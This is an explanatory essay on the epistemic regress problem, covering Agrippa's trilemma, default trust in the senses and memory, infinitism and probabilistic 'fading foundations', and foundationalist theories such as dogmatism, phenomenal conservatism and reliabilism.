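# Default trust and the limits of justification

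## The problem: every reason can be asked for a reason

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. One of its central notions is justification, which is what makes a belief reasonable to hold when the aim is truth. A belief can also be worth having for other reasons. For example, a patient's confidence that she will recover may help her recover even when the odds are poor. The Rebus Community's textbook chapter *Epistemic Justification* traces the topic to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks what a person with a true belief still needs in order to know. The obvious answer is a good reason, but a good reason is usually something else the person believes, and anyone can ask why she believes that. Asking this of every reason produces a series called the regress of reasons.

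Suppose a woman on her way to work believes that her train leaves at 9:10 because she read it on the station timetable. If asked why she trusts the timetable, she can say that the railway printed it and that on other mornings the trains have left at about the printed times. That answer relies on her memory of those mornings and on the assumption that trains will keep running as they have. If asked why she thinks she read the figures correctly, she can look again, but she would be using the same eyes. An optician tested them last spring and found nothing wrong, but she knows this because she heard the optician say so and remembers it. If asked why she trusts her memory, she can say that it matches her diary and that she has seldom found it wrong. But she needs her eyesight to read the diary, and she relies on memory for her memory's good record. Eventually she will say that she simply relies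 on her eyes and her memory, as everyone does, and has no further reason to give.

Asking what supports a reason is a serious question early on, even if it can seem like a children's game after many repetitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes someone who claims to be justified in believing that Fred will die soon because Fred has an untreatable cancer. Asked how he found out about the cancer, he answers that it is a hunch. His belief about Fred's death now looks no better supported than the hunch. If an unsupported reason lends no support in Fred's case, it is hard to see why it should lend any when the reason is "my eyes are reliable" and comes after eight questions.

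### Agrippa's five modes

Greek skeptics made a method out of this. The fullest surviving account comes from Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a work of the second or third century CE that describes the skeptical school named for Pyrrho. Sextus credits "later" skeptics with five modes, which are patterns of argument that lead a person to suspend judgment. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laërtius names their inventor as Agrippa, about whom almost nothing else is known. The modes are these:

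- Dispute: people disagree about the matter, philosophers and everyone else alike, and nobody has managed to settle it.
- Infinite regress: whatever someone brings forward as proof needs a further proof, and that needs another, so the argument has no place to begin.
- Relativity: a thing appears one way or another depending on who is judging and on what surrounds it, which leaves open what it is like in its own nature.
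- Hypothesis: the arguer, driven back from reason to reason, picks a starting point and claims to take it for granted without proof.
- Reciprocity, or circular reasoning: what ought to confirm the matter in question itself needs confirmation from that matter.

Dispute and relativity raise the question of which view is correct. In one of Sextus's examples, honey tastes sweet to healthy people and bitter to people with jaundice. Regress, hypothesis and reciprocity then rule out the ways of answering it. Philosophers now call these three Agrippa's trilemma.

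The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains why a chain of reasons has only three possible outcomes. Suppose someone defends a claim P with a ground Q, then defends Q with R, and so on. Either he gives a different ground each time forever, or the chain ends. If it ends, it ends either in P, which makes the argument circular, or in some other claim for which he gives no ground. Real arguments branch, since one claim may rest on several others, and they may circle back to a claim other than P. But any single branch will still go on forever, return to a claim already used, or stop. Aristotle had drawn a similar threefold division centuries before Sextus and had opted for stopping, at first principles that need no proof.

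Sextus shows the modes working together on a dispute about something the senses present. If we try to settle it with something else the senses present, that too is in question and needs another to support it, and a regress begins. If we appeal instead to something grasped by thought, that is also disputed. Confirming it by further thought starts a second regress, while confirming it by the senses is circular, because we appealed to thought to confirm what the senses present. Machuca (2015), in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, stresses that the modes work together. None of the three blocking modes is enough on its own, since a person who meets one can always try a different kind of answer. The three are effective together because each new answer leads into one of the other two.

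The remaining option is to declare a starting point without proof. Sextus objects that if one party may do this, his opponent may assume the opposite and deserves just as much credence. He adds that a true assumption becomes suspect when it is put forward as a mere assumption, and that everything built on a false one is unsound. Finally, if assuming were any help, one might as well assume the disputed conclusion outright. The objection about suspicion is the weakest, since a truth does not become doubtful because someone neglected to prove it. The last is much harder to answer, because if bare assumption can justify anything, it is unclear why it should justify only an argument's starting points and never its conclusion. But it leaves open whether every stopping point is a *bare* assumption. "I can see the board in front of me" at least does not obviously have the same standing as "let us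 suppose that the train leaves at 9:10".

### Suspending judgment without denying knowledge

The Pyrrhonists did not conclude from the trilemma that nobody knows anything, though readers often take it as proof of that. In Sextus's classification, dogmatists think they have found the truth, the skeptics of Plato's later Academy assert that nobody can find it, and Pyrrhonists go on looking. The claim that knowledge is impossible would itself need proof. The Pyrrhonist ends up suspending judgment, which requires having considered a question and neither believing nor disbelieving the proposition at issue.

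The standards behind the trilemma need not be the Pyrrhonist's own either. Machuca argues that Sextus borrows them from his opponents, some of whom explicitly rejected infinite regresses and circular proofs. Sextus may find the standards persuasive, having once been a dogmatist, but he does not assert that they are correct, so showing that they are mistaken would not refute the Pyrrhonist. The modern form of the puzzle is a problem for people who hold beliefs and think that circles, endless chains and bare assertions are poor support.

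Ancient critics objected that a person without beliefs could not live, or even leave a room without walking into a wall. Sextus answered that skeptics follow appearances: hunger leads them to food, and nature has equipped them to perceive and think. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to believing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Michael Frede, on whose reading a skeptic can believe that it is day simply because it looks like day, as long as he does not base the belief on an argument. If that is right, even the Pyrrhonist constantly relies on his senses, though he does not claim to have reasons for doing so.

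Finding fault with an argument is also different from suspending judgment on its conclusion. If someone says that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus predicted it, hardly anyone suspends judgment about tomorrow just because the argument is bad. Jonathan Barnes, who wrote a standard study of the modes, says that one should suspend judgment if the bad argument is the *only* thing that speaks for or against the claim. The trilemma attacks arguments, so under this condition it gives the woman reason to suspend judgment about her train only if nothing supports her belief except the arguments she could give.

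### Being justified and giving a justification

The word "justify" covers both a state and an activity. A belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold, given the aim of believing what is true. A person justifies a belief when she defends it to somebody, perhaps herself. Either can occur without the other. A three-year-old reasonably believes there is a dog in the garden when she sees one, though she could not defend the belief against a determined questioner. A practised debater may give excellent arguments for an opinion he holds out of prejudice. When the woman at the station runs out of answers, she stops defending her belief, but that does not settle whether the belief is still justified. The trilemma gets some of its force from how easily people confuse the state with the activity.

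Having no argument for a belief is likewise different from having no justification for it. A man with a headache does not infer that his head hurts from his other beliefs, and it would be odd to call his belief unreasonable for that reason. Philosophers call a belief basic if it is justified by something other than the person's other beliefs or the relations among their contents, as Howard-Snyder and Coffman define the term in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*. Whether there are any such beliefs is controversial. But the definition is coherent, so inferring "she has no justification" from "she has no argument" requires an extra premise, roughly that only beliefs can justify beliefs.

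Internalists and externalists disagree about what else can justify a belief. Internalists hold that the justification must lie within the believer's own perspective, as something she could become aware of by reflecting. Externalists hold that it can depend on facts she can't check by reflection, such as whether her eyesight usually produces true beliefs. An externalist can let the questions about the train stop at eyesight, because if the woman's eyes are reliable, she is justified whether or not she can show it. The internalist objects that she still can't tell whether she is justified. Someone whose vision was systematically wrong in a way that never came to light would find everything just as she does and could say all the same things. The externalist's answer also depends on her eyes being reliable, and anyone who wants to know whether they are will have to use her own eyes, or some other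 source whose reliability is equally open to question.

A defeater is different from a missing reason. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification a belief had. If a guard tells the woman that the 9:10 is cancelled, she has a defeater that counts directly against her belief. If she notices that the timetable is last year's, she has another kind, which doesn't show when the train goes but undermines her reason for thinking it goes at 9:10. If nobody has ever shown her that the railway's printer was competent, she lacks a reason she might have had, but nothing yet counts against her belief.

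Machuca notes that a fair number of epistemologists think it illegitimate to demand grounds for a belief that faces no real challenge. On their view, merely being asked "why?" does not oblige anyone to answer. Barnes, by contrast, thinks that one may always ask. Disagreement can supply a real challenge, because a dispute with somebody equally well informed is some evidence that one has made a mistake. A skeptic might also try to turn every missing reason into a defeater, by arguing that once a person *notices* that she has no reason to rely on her eyes, the discovery itself counts against relying on them. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about justification that needs an argument.

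### Trust, belief and reliance

The woman's last answer was that she relies on her eyes and her memory. Philosophers often say "trusts" instead of "relies on", but the word needs care because most of their writing on trust is about trusting people.

To rely on something is to plan as if it will happen. We can do this even when we have doubts, and we can rely on objects as well as people. Trust in a person is usually thought to be reliance plus something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Annette Baier's test for the difference, which is that an alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, whereas a friend who fails to turn up may have betrayed her. Baier thought the additional element was the other person's goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that it is a commitment.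 If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on him. If he has in effect promised to bring me lunch, I trust him, and have grounds for complaint when he does not.

Trust also differs from belief. One can fully expect a selfish man to act selfishly without trusting him to do anything. Parents sometimes trust a teenager with the car while suspecting that he will abuse it, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that trust, at least in ordinary cases, includes a belief that the trusted person will do what they are trusted to do. Others think an attitude such as optimism is enough.

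By these standards nobody trusts her own eyes, because eyes have no goodwill and make no commitments. But we also use "trust" in a looser sense, which Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls predictive. When we trust that the car will start or that the ice will hold, we rely on it and believe that it will. Even this sense is a little too strong here, because most people have never formed an opinion about whether their memory is reliable. They simply take it that they locked the door, because they remember locking it.

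Trusting one's senses and memory is like trusting a friend, in that one depends on them without checking first and risks being let down. Someone who accepts what she sees and remembers could not do all the checking in advance even if she wanted to. "Belief" would suggest a considered judgment about the senses that few people have reached. "Reliance" is accurate but so broad that it also covers sitting on a chair. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, uses "trust" for a related purpose, to name a way of accepting a proposition that one may have grounds to accept without having evidence that it is true.

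Default trust is reliance on a source before having evidence that it is reliable. A source is any way of forming beliefs, such as sight, memory, induction (reasoning from past cases to new ones) or the testimony of others. Infants are the clearest case. Railton (2016) observes in *Moral Learning* that infants could hardly begin to learn without "trust without evidence of reliability" in their senses and memory, since they would need both to gather the evidence. He thinks such trust can become more discriminating with experience. The woman at the station is in a similar position to infants, because although she now has a great deal of evidence about her eyes, she gathered it by looking, listening and remembering.

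People object to this kind of trust because it starts without evidence and because it can ignore evidence that comes later, and the two objections are easy to confuse. Faulkner runs them together in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, where he remarks that trust need not rest on evidence and can also show "a wilful insensitivity to the evidence". Trust is blinding only when it keeps its holder from noticing or responding to evidence against what she trusts. A visitor who asks the first stranger she meets for directions has no evidence that he knows the town, but her trust is not blinding, because she will turn back if the road ends at a river. A patient who chose his surgeon after careful research has blinding trust if he now refuses to hear about her recent mistakes.

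Default trust, as defined above, begins without a reason, while blinding trust keeps a person from taking defeaters into account. Defending trust against one of these charges does not defend it against the other. People who rely on their senses sometimes correct their mistakes, but that is a poor argument for relying on the senses if the reliance was unreasonable from the start. The question therefore concerns a person who relies on a source such as sight, memory, induction or logic, and who could not have obtained any evidence she has of its reliability without already relying on that source or on others in the same position. As long as she remains able to notice and respond to evidence against the source, is her reliance reasonable with a view to truth?

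## The regress argument and endless chains of reasons

The Pyrrhonists took the trilemma as a reason to suspend judgment. Foundationalists use almost the same premises to argue that some beliefs are basic. Their argument goes back to Aristotle.

### Aristotle on demonstration

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle defines demonstration as a proof that gives scientific knowledge of its conclusion. He describes two groups of opponents who agree that demonstration is the only way to know anything. One group concludes that nobody has such knowledge. It argues that if premises always need proof from earlier premises, the series never ends, and "one cannot traverse an infinite series". If the series ends, nobody has proved the premises it ends in, so nobody knows them, and whatever follows from them rests only on supposition. The other group thinks we can demonstrate everything, because proofs may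 run in a circle.

Aristotle grants that nobody can get through an infinite series, but he rejects the assumption that the two groups share. He holds that we know some premises without demonstrating them, and he calls these premises immediate. He also rejects circular demonstration. He argues that the premises of a demonstration must be prior to the conclusion and better known than it, and that one thing cannot be both prior and posterior to another.

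According to *Avoiding Infinite Regress*, a study of these chapters, Aristotle at first only states this solution and gives a proper proof much later in the book. The proof concerns general terms. We show that robins are animals by putting a third term, "bird", between "robin" and "animal". If there were always room for another term, there could be infinitely many between any two. Aristotle argues that this is impossible, because a series of terms that apply to one another ends in both directions. Even if he is right about how the terms of a science are ordered, it does not follow that an ordinary person's reasons for an ordinary belief must run out. Scholars also have doubts about his shorter arguments. Duncombe (2023), in *Infinite Regress Arguments as per impossibile Arguments in Aristotle*, notes that recent writers find it unclear whether Aristotle's regress arguments work in general.

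### The argument premise by premise

Modern foundationalists ask about justified belief where Aristotle asked about scientific knowledge. Hasan, in *Is Theism Rational?*, distinguishes four ways in which a series of supporting beliefs might go, and with his list the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person has a justified belief that depends on her other beliefs for its justification. Any line of support traced back from it must (a) go on forever without repeating, (b) return to a belief already on the line, (c) end in a belief that is not justified, or (d) end in a belief that is justified but does not depend on other beliefs for its justification.
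2. A line that goes on forever cannot justify the belief.
3. A line that returns to an earlier belief cannot justify it.
4. A line that ends in an unjustified belief cannot justify it.
5. So every line of support must end as (d) describes, in a basic belief.
6. A justified belief that did not depend on other beliefs in the first place would itself be basic.
7. So if any belief is justified, some belief is basic.

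The trilemma has one option for a chain that stops, which the regress argument splits into (c) and (d). Premise 4, which rules out (c), is hard to deny because, as Hasan says, justifying beliefs would otherwise be much too easy. Premise 3 is more controversial because coherentists think that beliefs support one another in a web, not in a line.

The argument's conclusion is that if anyone has a justified belief, then there are basic beliefs. Hasan recommends this conditional reading, since the argument starts by supposing that somebody has a justified belief. A skeptic can accept all seven steps, add that no belief is basic, and infer that no belief is justified. Klein, in *Infinitism*, counts David Hume as a skeptical foundationalist and John Locke and Aristotle as non-skeptical ones. Anyone who wants to conclude unconditionally that there are basic beliefs needs independent grounds for thinking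 so. Foundationalists usually offer examples, such as a person's belief that he has a headache.

The argument also establishes very little about what basic beliefs are like. It reaches them by elimination, so it shows only that they are justified and that other beliefs don't justify them. They might be about sensations, tables and trains, or simple arithmetic. There might be too few of them to support most of what people believe. Even if every line of support ends in a basic belief, the lines need not all end in the same one, just as every mammal has a mother but no one animal is the mother of every mammal.

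### Klein's endless reasons

Premise 2 long seemed too obvious to need defending. Peter Klein (2006), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, complains that Laurence BonJour, Robert Audi and William Alston all recognized the endless chain as a possible answer to the regress but dismissed it without careful argument. Klein is the main defender of that answer, called infinitism. He holds that a justified belief requires a series of reasons that never ends and never repeats.

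*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) sets out the two principles on which his case rests. The first rules out circular reasoning. If A is among the reasons for B, then B cannot be among the reasons for A. The second rules out arbitrary stopping points. If a person has a justification for a belief, she has a reason available for it, a reason available for that reason, and so on. Together, the principles leave an endless series of reasons as the only option.

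A foundationalist will reject the principle about arbitrary stops, since it amounts to denying that there are basic beliefs, so Klein argues for it. Suppose a man stops giving reasons at some belief and says this is a proper place to stop because the belief has a special feature, such as coming from the senses. Klein asks whether having that feature makes the belief more likely to be true. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who exempts every belief formed on a Wednesday from the demand for reasons. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has any reason to think that beliefs formed on a Wednesday are better than those formed on a Friday. If the man says that coming from the senses does make a belief more likely to be true, he has given a further reason, so the chain continues. If he says that it doesn't, or that he has no idea, his right to keep holding the belief is in doubt.

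This is a good argument about a person who has heard and understood the question, but it is less clear what it shows about a three-year-old who sees a dog. Klein concedes that a proposition can be justified for someone even if she isn't justified in thinking that it is justified. But he thinks the most valuable kind of knowledge belongs to people who can defend their beliefs when challenged. A foundationalist may reply that this ability is good to have but that justification doesn't require it.

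The oldest objection to infinitism is Aristotle's point that nobody can get through an infinite series. Inference takes time, and human lives are finite. Klein agrees but replies that nobody has to. A proposition is justified for someone only if an endless series of reasons is available to her, but for her actual belief to be justified, she need only have produced enough of those reasons. How many is enough depends on the circumstances, including which questions anyone has seriously raised. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain, Klein counts a reason as available if it really is a reason and the person can call on it, even if she has never thought of it. Hardly anyone has considered whether 366 + 71 = 437, but most people can work it out on request. A finite mind may well have infinitely many things available to it in this sense.

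Sums are a favorable case, however, because a single rule generates all of them. The infinitist needs an endless series in which each member is a reason for the one before. The woman at the station reached her eyes and her memory after a few steps and then had no more reasons to offer. Klein can always ask her why that is a good place to stop, but her answers will soon start to repeat, and a series that repeats is a circle, which his own principle forbids. Some critics also suspect that the later reasons would become too complicated for anyone to grasp. If the reasons only have to be available to her, she doesn't have to think infinitely many thoughts, but this doesn't show that the reasons exist.

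Another objection would apply even to an immortal with unlimited memory. Carl Ginet, whom Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote, holds that inference can transfer justification from premises to a conclusion but cannot create it. R. J. Hankinson compares an endless chain of reasons to an endless train in which each carriage moves because the one in front moves. Without a locomotive, we still have no explanation of why the train is moving at all.

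Klein thinks reasoning does more than pass justification along. In his view, finding and citing a reason gives a belief a new kind of support that the reason itself may not yet have. An anonymous reviewer asked him about a reason that the believer formed unreliably and has no further reason to accept. Klein answered that such a reason has no justification to pass on, but that the belief still gains some support when the believer cites it, though not enough for knowledge. This is difficult to accept, because it implies that the man who expects Fred to die soon is slightly better justified for having cited his hunch that Fred has cancer. Citing the hunch tells his listeners what to check, but it doesn't seem to make Fred's death any more likely.

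Klein is more convincing when he says that justification can grow as a person adds reasons. Someone who can explain why she trusts the timetable does seem better placed than someone who can't. But a later paper with the same main title as Klein's chapter, *Infinitism* (2024), argues that this is no reason to prefer his view, because foundationalists and coherentists can say the same. A foundationalist can hold that the woman's justification starts with what she sees on the board and grows when she asks the guard, without requiring an endless supply of reasons. According to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, Klein later tried to bring his view closer to foundationalism and allowed that a belief may be basic in one context and not in another.

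Another worry is that endless chains are too easy to construct. Hasan points out that any belief follows from some other belief, which follows from another, and so on. For example, "the train leaves at 9:10" follows from "it is Tuesday and the train leaves at 9:10", which follows from "it is raining, it is Tuesday and the train leaves at 9:10", and one can keep adding facts forever without repeating oneself. One can do the same for "the train does not leave at 9:10". If such a series were enough, both beliefs would be justified. Klein can reply that these are not real reasons and so are not available in his sense. But his reply then depends on what makes one proposition a reason for another, which he deliberately leaves open.

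### An endless chain of probabilities

Atkinson and Peijnenburg think the question has to be answered before anyone can say whether endless chains justify beliefs. They propose, as a minimum condition, that a belief must be more probable if the reason for it is true than if the reason is false. They do not claim that this is sufficient for justification, but it is enough to test a well-known argument that an endless chain of merely probable reasons cannot support a belief.

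The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. He considered a chain in which one belief is probable given a second, the second is probable given a third, and so on, and he multiplied the probabilities together. Even at 0.99 per step, a hundred steps reduce the product to about 0.37, and if the steps never end, it falls to zero. Hans Reichenbach disputed this with him for some twenty years. Bertrand Russell independently made the same argument in 1948 and admitted the mistake when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis doubted that the corrected calculation could give anything other than zero and challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without taking up the challenge.

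Lewis had overlooked the fact that a belief can be true even when the reason for it is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with bacteria, which have only one parent. Let E0 be the proposition that a certain bacterium has some trait, E1 that its mother had it, E2 that its grandmother had it, and so on. Let a be the probability that a bacterium has the trait if its mother had it, and b the probability that it has the trait if its mother lacked it. Both possibilities contribute to the probability of E0:

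P(E0) = aP(E1) + b(1 − P(E1)) = b + (a − b)P(E1)

Lewis's calculation contains only the term aP(E1). If a and b are the same in every generation, then P(E1) = b + (a − b)P(E2), and we can put this into the first equation:

P(E0) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)^2 P(E2)

After n such steps the result is:

P(E0) = b[1 + (a − b) + (a − b)^2 + … + (a − b)^(n−1)] + (a − b)^n P(En)

The only unknown on the right is P(En), the probability of the most distant reason, or ground. When a and b both lie strictly between 0 and 1, and a is larger than b, the number a − b is a positive fraction, so (a − b)^n shrinks toward zero as the chain gets longer, and the ground's contribution shrinks with it. The sum in the square brackets approaches 1/(1 − a + b). An endless chain therefore gives E0 a definite probability:

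P(E0) = b/(1 − a + b)

If a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, this is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The probability settles there because the losses and gains of the trait cancel out. If 80 percent of one generation have the trait, 1 percent of their offspring lose it, which is 0.8 percent of the next generation. Of the offspring of the other 20 percent, 4 percent gain it, which is also 0.8 percent.

With the same values, the formula gives these probabilities for E0 when the ground is certainly true and when it is certainly false:

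| Links between E0 and the ground | Ground certainly true | Ground certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.321 |
| 25 | 0.855 | 0.578 |
| 50 | 0.815 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.795 |
| No end | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The gap between the last two columns is always (a − b)^n, which is the weight of the ground. At 100 links it is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so it makes almost no difference to E0 whether the ground is true or false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". But people's actual reasons seldom go back a hundred steps, and at ten links the ground still has a weight of about 0.6.

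The result refutes Lewis's argument and also helps answer the objections to Klein. A person with a finite mind doesn't have to work through an endless chain, because a few links may be enough to show roughly where the probability will end up. If a = 0.95 and b = 0.45, four links already confine it to between 0.84 and 0.91, whatever the ground may be, and the limit is 0.9. The more reasons a person can consider, the more precise the estimate. Hankinson's train analogy assumes that each carriage gets all of its motion from the one in front. In a chain of probabilities, each link adds something of its own, as if each carriage had a small motor, because b is the chance that a belief is true even though the reason for it is false.

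If b is zero and a is less than 1, Lewis is right that the probability of E0 falls to zero. Even when b is above zero, a chain of apparently strong reasons can still lead to a low probability. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.01, the limit is only about 0.09, and nobody would call a belief justified because it has a 9 percent chance of being true.

The ground does not always fade. If each proposition is true exactly when the next one is, so that a = 1 and b = 0, then all of them have the same probability and the chain does not determine what it is. The ground can also keep part of its weight at any distance when a and b vary from link to link, if a approaches 1 and b approaches 0 fast enough along the chain. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the weight never falls below one half. They show that such cases are exceptional and arise when the links come very close to strict logical implication,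 the sort of link Aristotle had in mind.

Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith object that computing a probability is not the same as having a reason. They imagine Carl, who is brilliant at calculating with conditional probabilities but cannot understand some of the propositions involved. His calculations surely don't justify him in believing those propositions. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree, and say they never took calculation to be sufficient. Premise 2 still needs a better defense than it has usually had. An endless chain can give a belief a definite and even high probability, and whether that amounts to justification depends largely on where a and b come from.

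### What supports the two numbers

For the bacteria, a and b come from experiments. Somebody examined many bacteria whose mothers had the trait and many whose mothers lacked it, and counted how many in each group had it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that in an endless chain these conditional probabilities contain all the evidence from the world. They compare the bacteria with a fairy tale in which mothers pass on a magical power to turn princes into frogs. If the tale includes the same two numbers, the formula gives 0.8 there as well, but nobody got the tale's numbers by observing anything.

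They give the same answer to the worry that endless chains are too easy to construct. Anyone can invent values of a and b that make "this bacterium lacks the trait" highly probable, but experiments have already fixed the values. That is a good reply, and it means that the experiments, not the endlessness of the chain, distinguish a justified belief from a fiction.

A foundationalist may therefore say that a and b are simply the new foundation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg foresee this and don't want to quarrel over the word, but they insist that a and b differ from traditional basic beliefs. A traditional basic belief is a belief that something is the case or has a certain probability, whereas a conditional probability is only how likely something is *if* something else is the case. This difference counts against any foundationalist who thinks that the evidence must enter at the far end of the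 chain, through a belief that is probable or certain in its own right. But it doesn't protect a and b from being questioned, because someone can still ask a person why she believes that a bacterium has a 99 percent chance of having the trait if its mother had it.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept this. They say that a and b can each become the target of a further chain, so that the chain grows into a network, and that the influence of distant grounds fades there too. But the new chains have their own conditional probabilities, which also need values. However far the calculation is extended, it takes some numbers as given and works out how little depends on the ground once we have them. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say openly that they assume there is a real world and that empirical facts can justify beliefs about it, and that they are not trying to refute the skeptic.

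The original question was what supports the hundredth reason, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg have shown that the answer may hardly matter. The question now is what supports the numbers 0.99 and 0.04. The experimenter looked at the bacteria, relied on her memory or her notes for the tally, and expected other bacteria to behave like the ones she had counted. Her reliance on sight, memory and induction does not diminish as the chain gets longer, because every link uses the same two numbers. Suppose she had misread three in every hundred of the bacteria whose mothers lacked the trait, so that b was really 0.01. The limit would then be 0.5 instead of 0.8, and adding more generations to the chain would not correct the mistake.

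## Foundationalism: beliefs justified without other beliefs

The experimenter who counted the bacteria saw that a given one had the trait, rather than inferring it. If her belief is justified without support from any other belief, it is basic, and the questions can stop there. According to Hasan, most epistemologists today are foundationalists of some sort, and think that other justified beliefs ultimately depend on beliefs like hers. But they need to explain how stopping at such a belief differs from making the kind of bare assumption that Sextus attacked.

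Many foundationalists start from the fact that an experience doesn't need a reason. If a woman at a station is asked why she believes that her train leaves at 9:10, she can give a reason, such as the timetable on the wall. If she is asked why she has a headache, she can give only a cause, such as a bad night's sleep, and nobody would call the headache unjustified. So if experiences can justify beliefs, a line of support can end in something that needs no support itself. People also can't swap an experience for its opposite at will, as they can an assumption. An opponent can assume that there is no timetable on the wall, but he can't see a bare wall just by deciding to.

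Foundationalism doesn't require basic beliefs to be certain. BonJour (1978) points out in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that they need only be adequately justified to stop the regress. He also describes a weaker foundationalism, in which each basic belief has only a little justification of its own and must gain the rest by fitting together with other beliefs.

### Acquaintance with one's own experience

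Descartes is often read as wanting a foundation of beliefs that cannot be mistaken. "I exist" qualifies, since nobody could believe it falsely. Unfortunately, so does any mathematical theorem that someone believes, even if they barely understand it, because a theorem can't be false. Hardly any other beliefs qualify.

Bertrand Russell looked instead to acquaintance, a relation in which a person is directly aware of something, without inference. A woman in pain is acquainted with her pain, but not with anyone else's pain or with next week's weather. Acquaintance also requires that its object exist. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* explains, a man who hallucinates a pink rat is not acquainted with a rat, since there isn't one. Defenders of acquaintance say little to define it further, but point to cases such as a pain that a person stops noticing during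 an absorbing conversation and then notices again.

Being acquainted with a fact may not be enough to justify a belief about it. For example, a man who is bad at naming shades might see a shade and correctly believe that it is fuchsia, but only by guessing. Richard Fumerton therefore requires acquaintance with three things: the experience, the thought that one is having it, and the correspondence between them. Someone acquainted with all three is directly aware of everything that makes her thought true, and nothing more seems necessary to justify it. Fumerton still allows for mistakes, since he thinks acquaintance with one shade can justify a false belief that it is a very similar one.

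This is a persuasive account of how the woman knows that she has a headache, but it gives her few basic beliefs. They concern her present experience and perhaps some simple truths of logic. She has to infer the rest, including the timetable, the train and everything that happened yesterday. Many acquaintance theorists add that an inference justifies its conclusion only if the person is also justified in thinking that the premise makes the conclusion probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this requirement with the example of a man who predicts Fred's death from a short "lifeline" on Fred's palm. Even if such lines did predict early death, the man would be unjustified unless he had reason to think so. By the same standard, the woman needs a reason to think that experiences like hers make it probable that there is a timetable on the wall. She can't get one by checking how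 often such experiences occur when a timetable is there, because she would have only more experiences to check with. The remaining possibility is that she knows the connection without inferring it, an idea the Encyclopedia admits is not popular.

### Seemings that justify unless defeated

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) avoids the long inference by letting beliefs about the timetable itself be basic. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, when it looks to someone as if something is so, she thereby has justification for believing it. This justification is immediate, meaning that it doesn't rest on her justification for believing anything else. She doesn't need to have noticed that she is having an experience or to have any opinion about her eyes.

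The name "dogmatism" is misleading, because the justification lasts only as long as nothing defeats it. A person would lose it if she learned that her eyes were malfunctioning. Pryor also imagines someone who sees a ticker tape running across the bottom of his visual field, with the message that he is a brain in a vat. That person would need some way to rule that out. Most people have no such evidence, and Pryor thinks they can trust what they see by default, without ruling anything out first.

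Pryor holds that perception immediately justifies only beliefs about what an experience directly represents. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge may believe at once that the tank is empty, but his justification depends partly on what he knows about gauges. Pryor leaves it to psychologists to find out whether experience directly represents whole hands or only the surfaces facing the viewer. Either way, "there is something flat and white ahead" is a better candidate for immediate justification than "the train leaves at 9:10".

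Pryor's positive argument is that it is natural to say that seeing a hand justifies a person in believing there is one, and that we should keep natural views until an objection forces us to give them up. He thinks many common objections confuse immediate justification with something stronger, such as infallibility. For example, a person may need many other beliefs to understand what a hand is, but it doesn't follow that those beliefs are her reasons for thinking she sees one. Pryor wants to show that people who already trust their senses need not accept the skeptic's premises. He doesn't expect his argument to persuade a skeptic.

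Michael Huemer extends the idea beyond the senses. His principle, phenomenal conservatism, is that if it seems to a person that something is so, and she has no defeaters, she has at least some justification for believing it. Seemings include apparent memories and intuitions, such as the obviousness of "if a = b and b = c, then a = c". Seemings are distinct from beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and believe they are equal. Huemer's principle therefore differs from the much less plausible view that merely believing something gives a person some justification for it. On that view, a man who believed for no reason that a beach had an even number of grains of sand would have some justification for his belief.

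Huemer also argues that denying his principle is self-defeating. Apart from wishful thinking and the like, people believe what they do because it seems true to them, or because they inferred it from things that seem true. A critic who rejects the principle does so because it seems false to him. If seemings justify nothing, his rejection is unjustified too. BonJour replied that a critic need only accept that *some* seemings justify beliefs. His reply seems right, and it means Huemer's argument can't establish which ones do.

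In *Evidence Is Seemings*, a restatement of his view, even Huemer says that a person needs evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep it. Keeping it requires only that memory is working normally and that no defeater has turned up. On his account, most of what the woman believes about trains at this moment is justified simply because she has neither forgotten it nor found anything against it.

### Reliable processes

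According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified by the process that produced it, which must yield mostly true beliefs. Justification requires neither acquaintance nor seemings. Some processes, such as sight, start from stimuli and not from other beliefs, and if they are reliable, the beliefs they produce are justified and basic. Other processes, such as inference, start from beliefs. They need only yield mostly true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true, and they justify a conclusion only if the starting beliefs were justified. To exclude defeaters, Goldman adds that the person must have had no other reliable process available that would have led her to withhold the belief.

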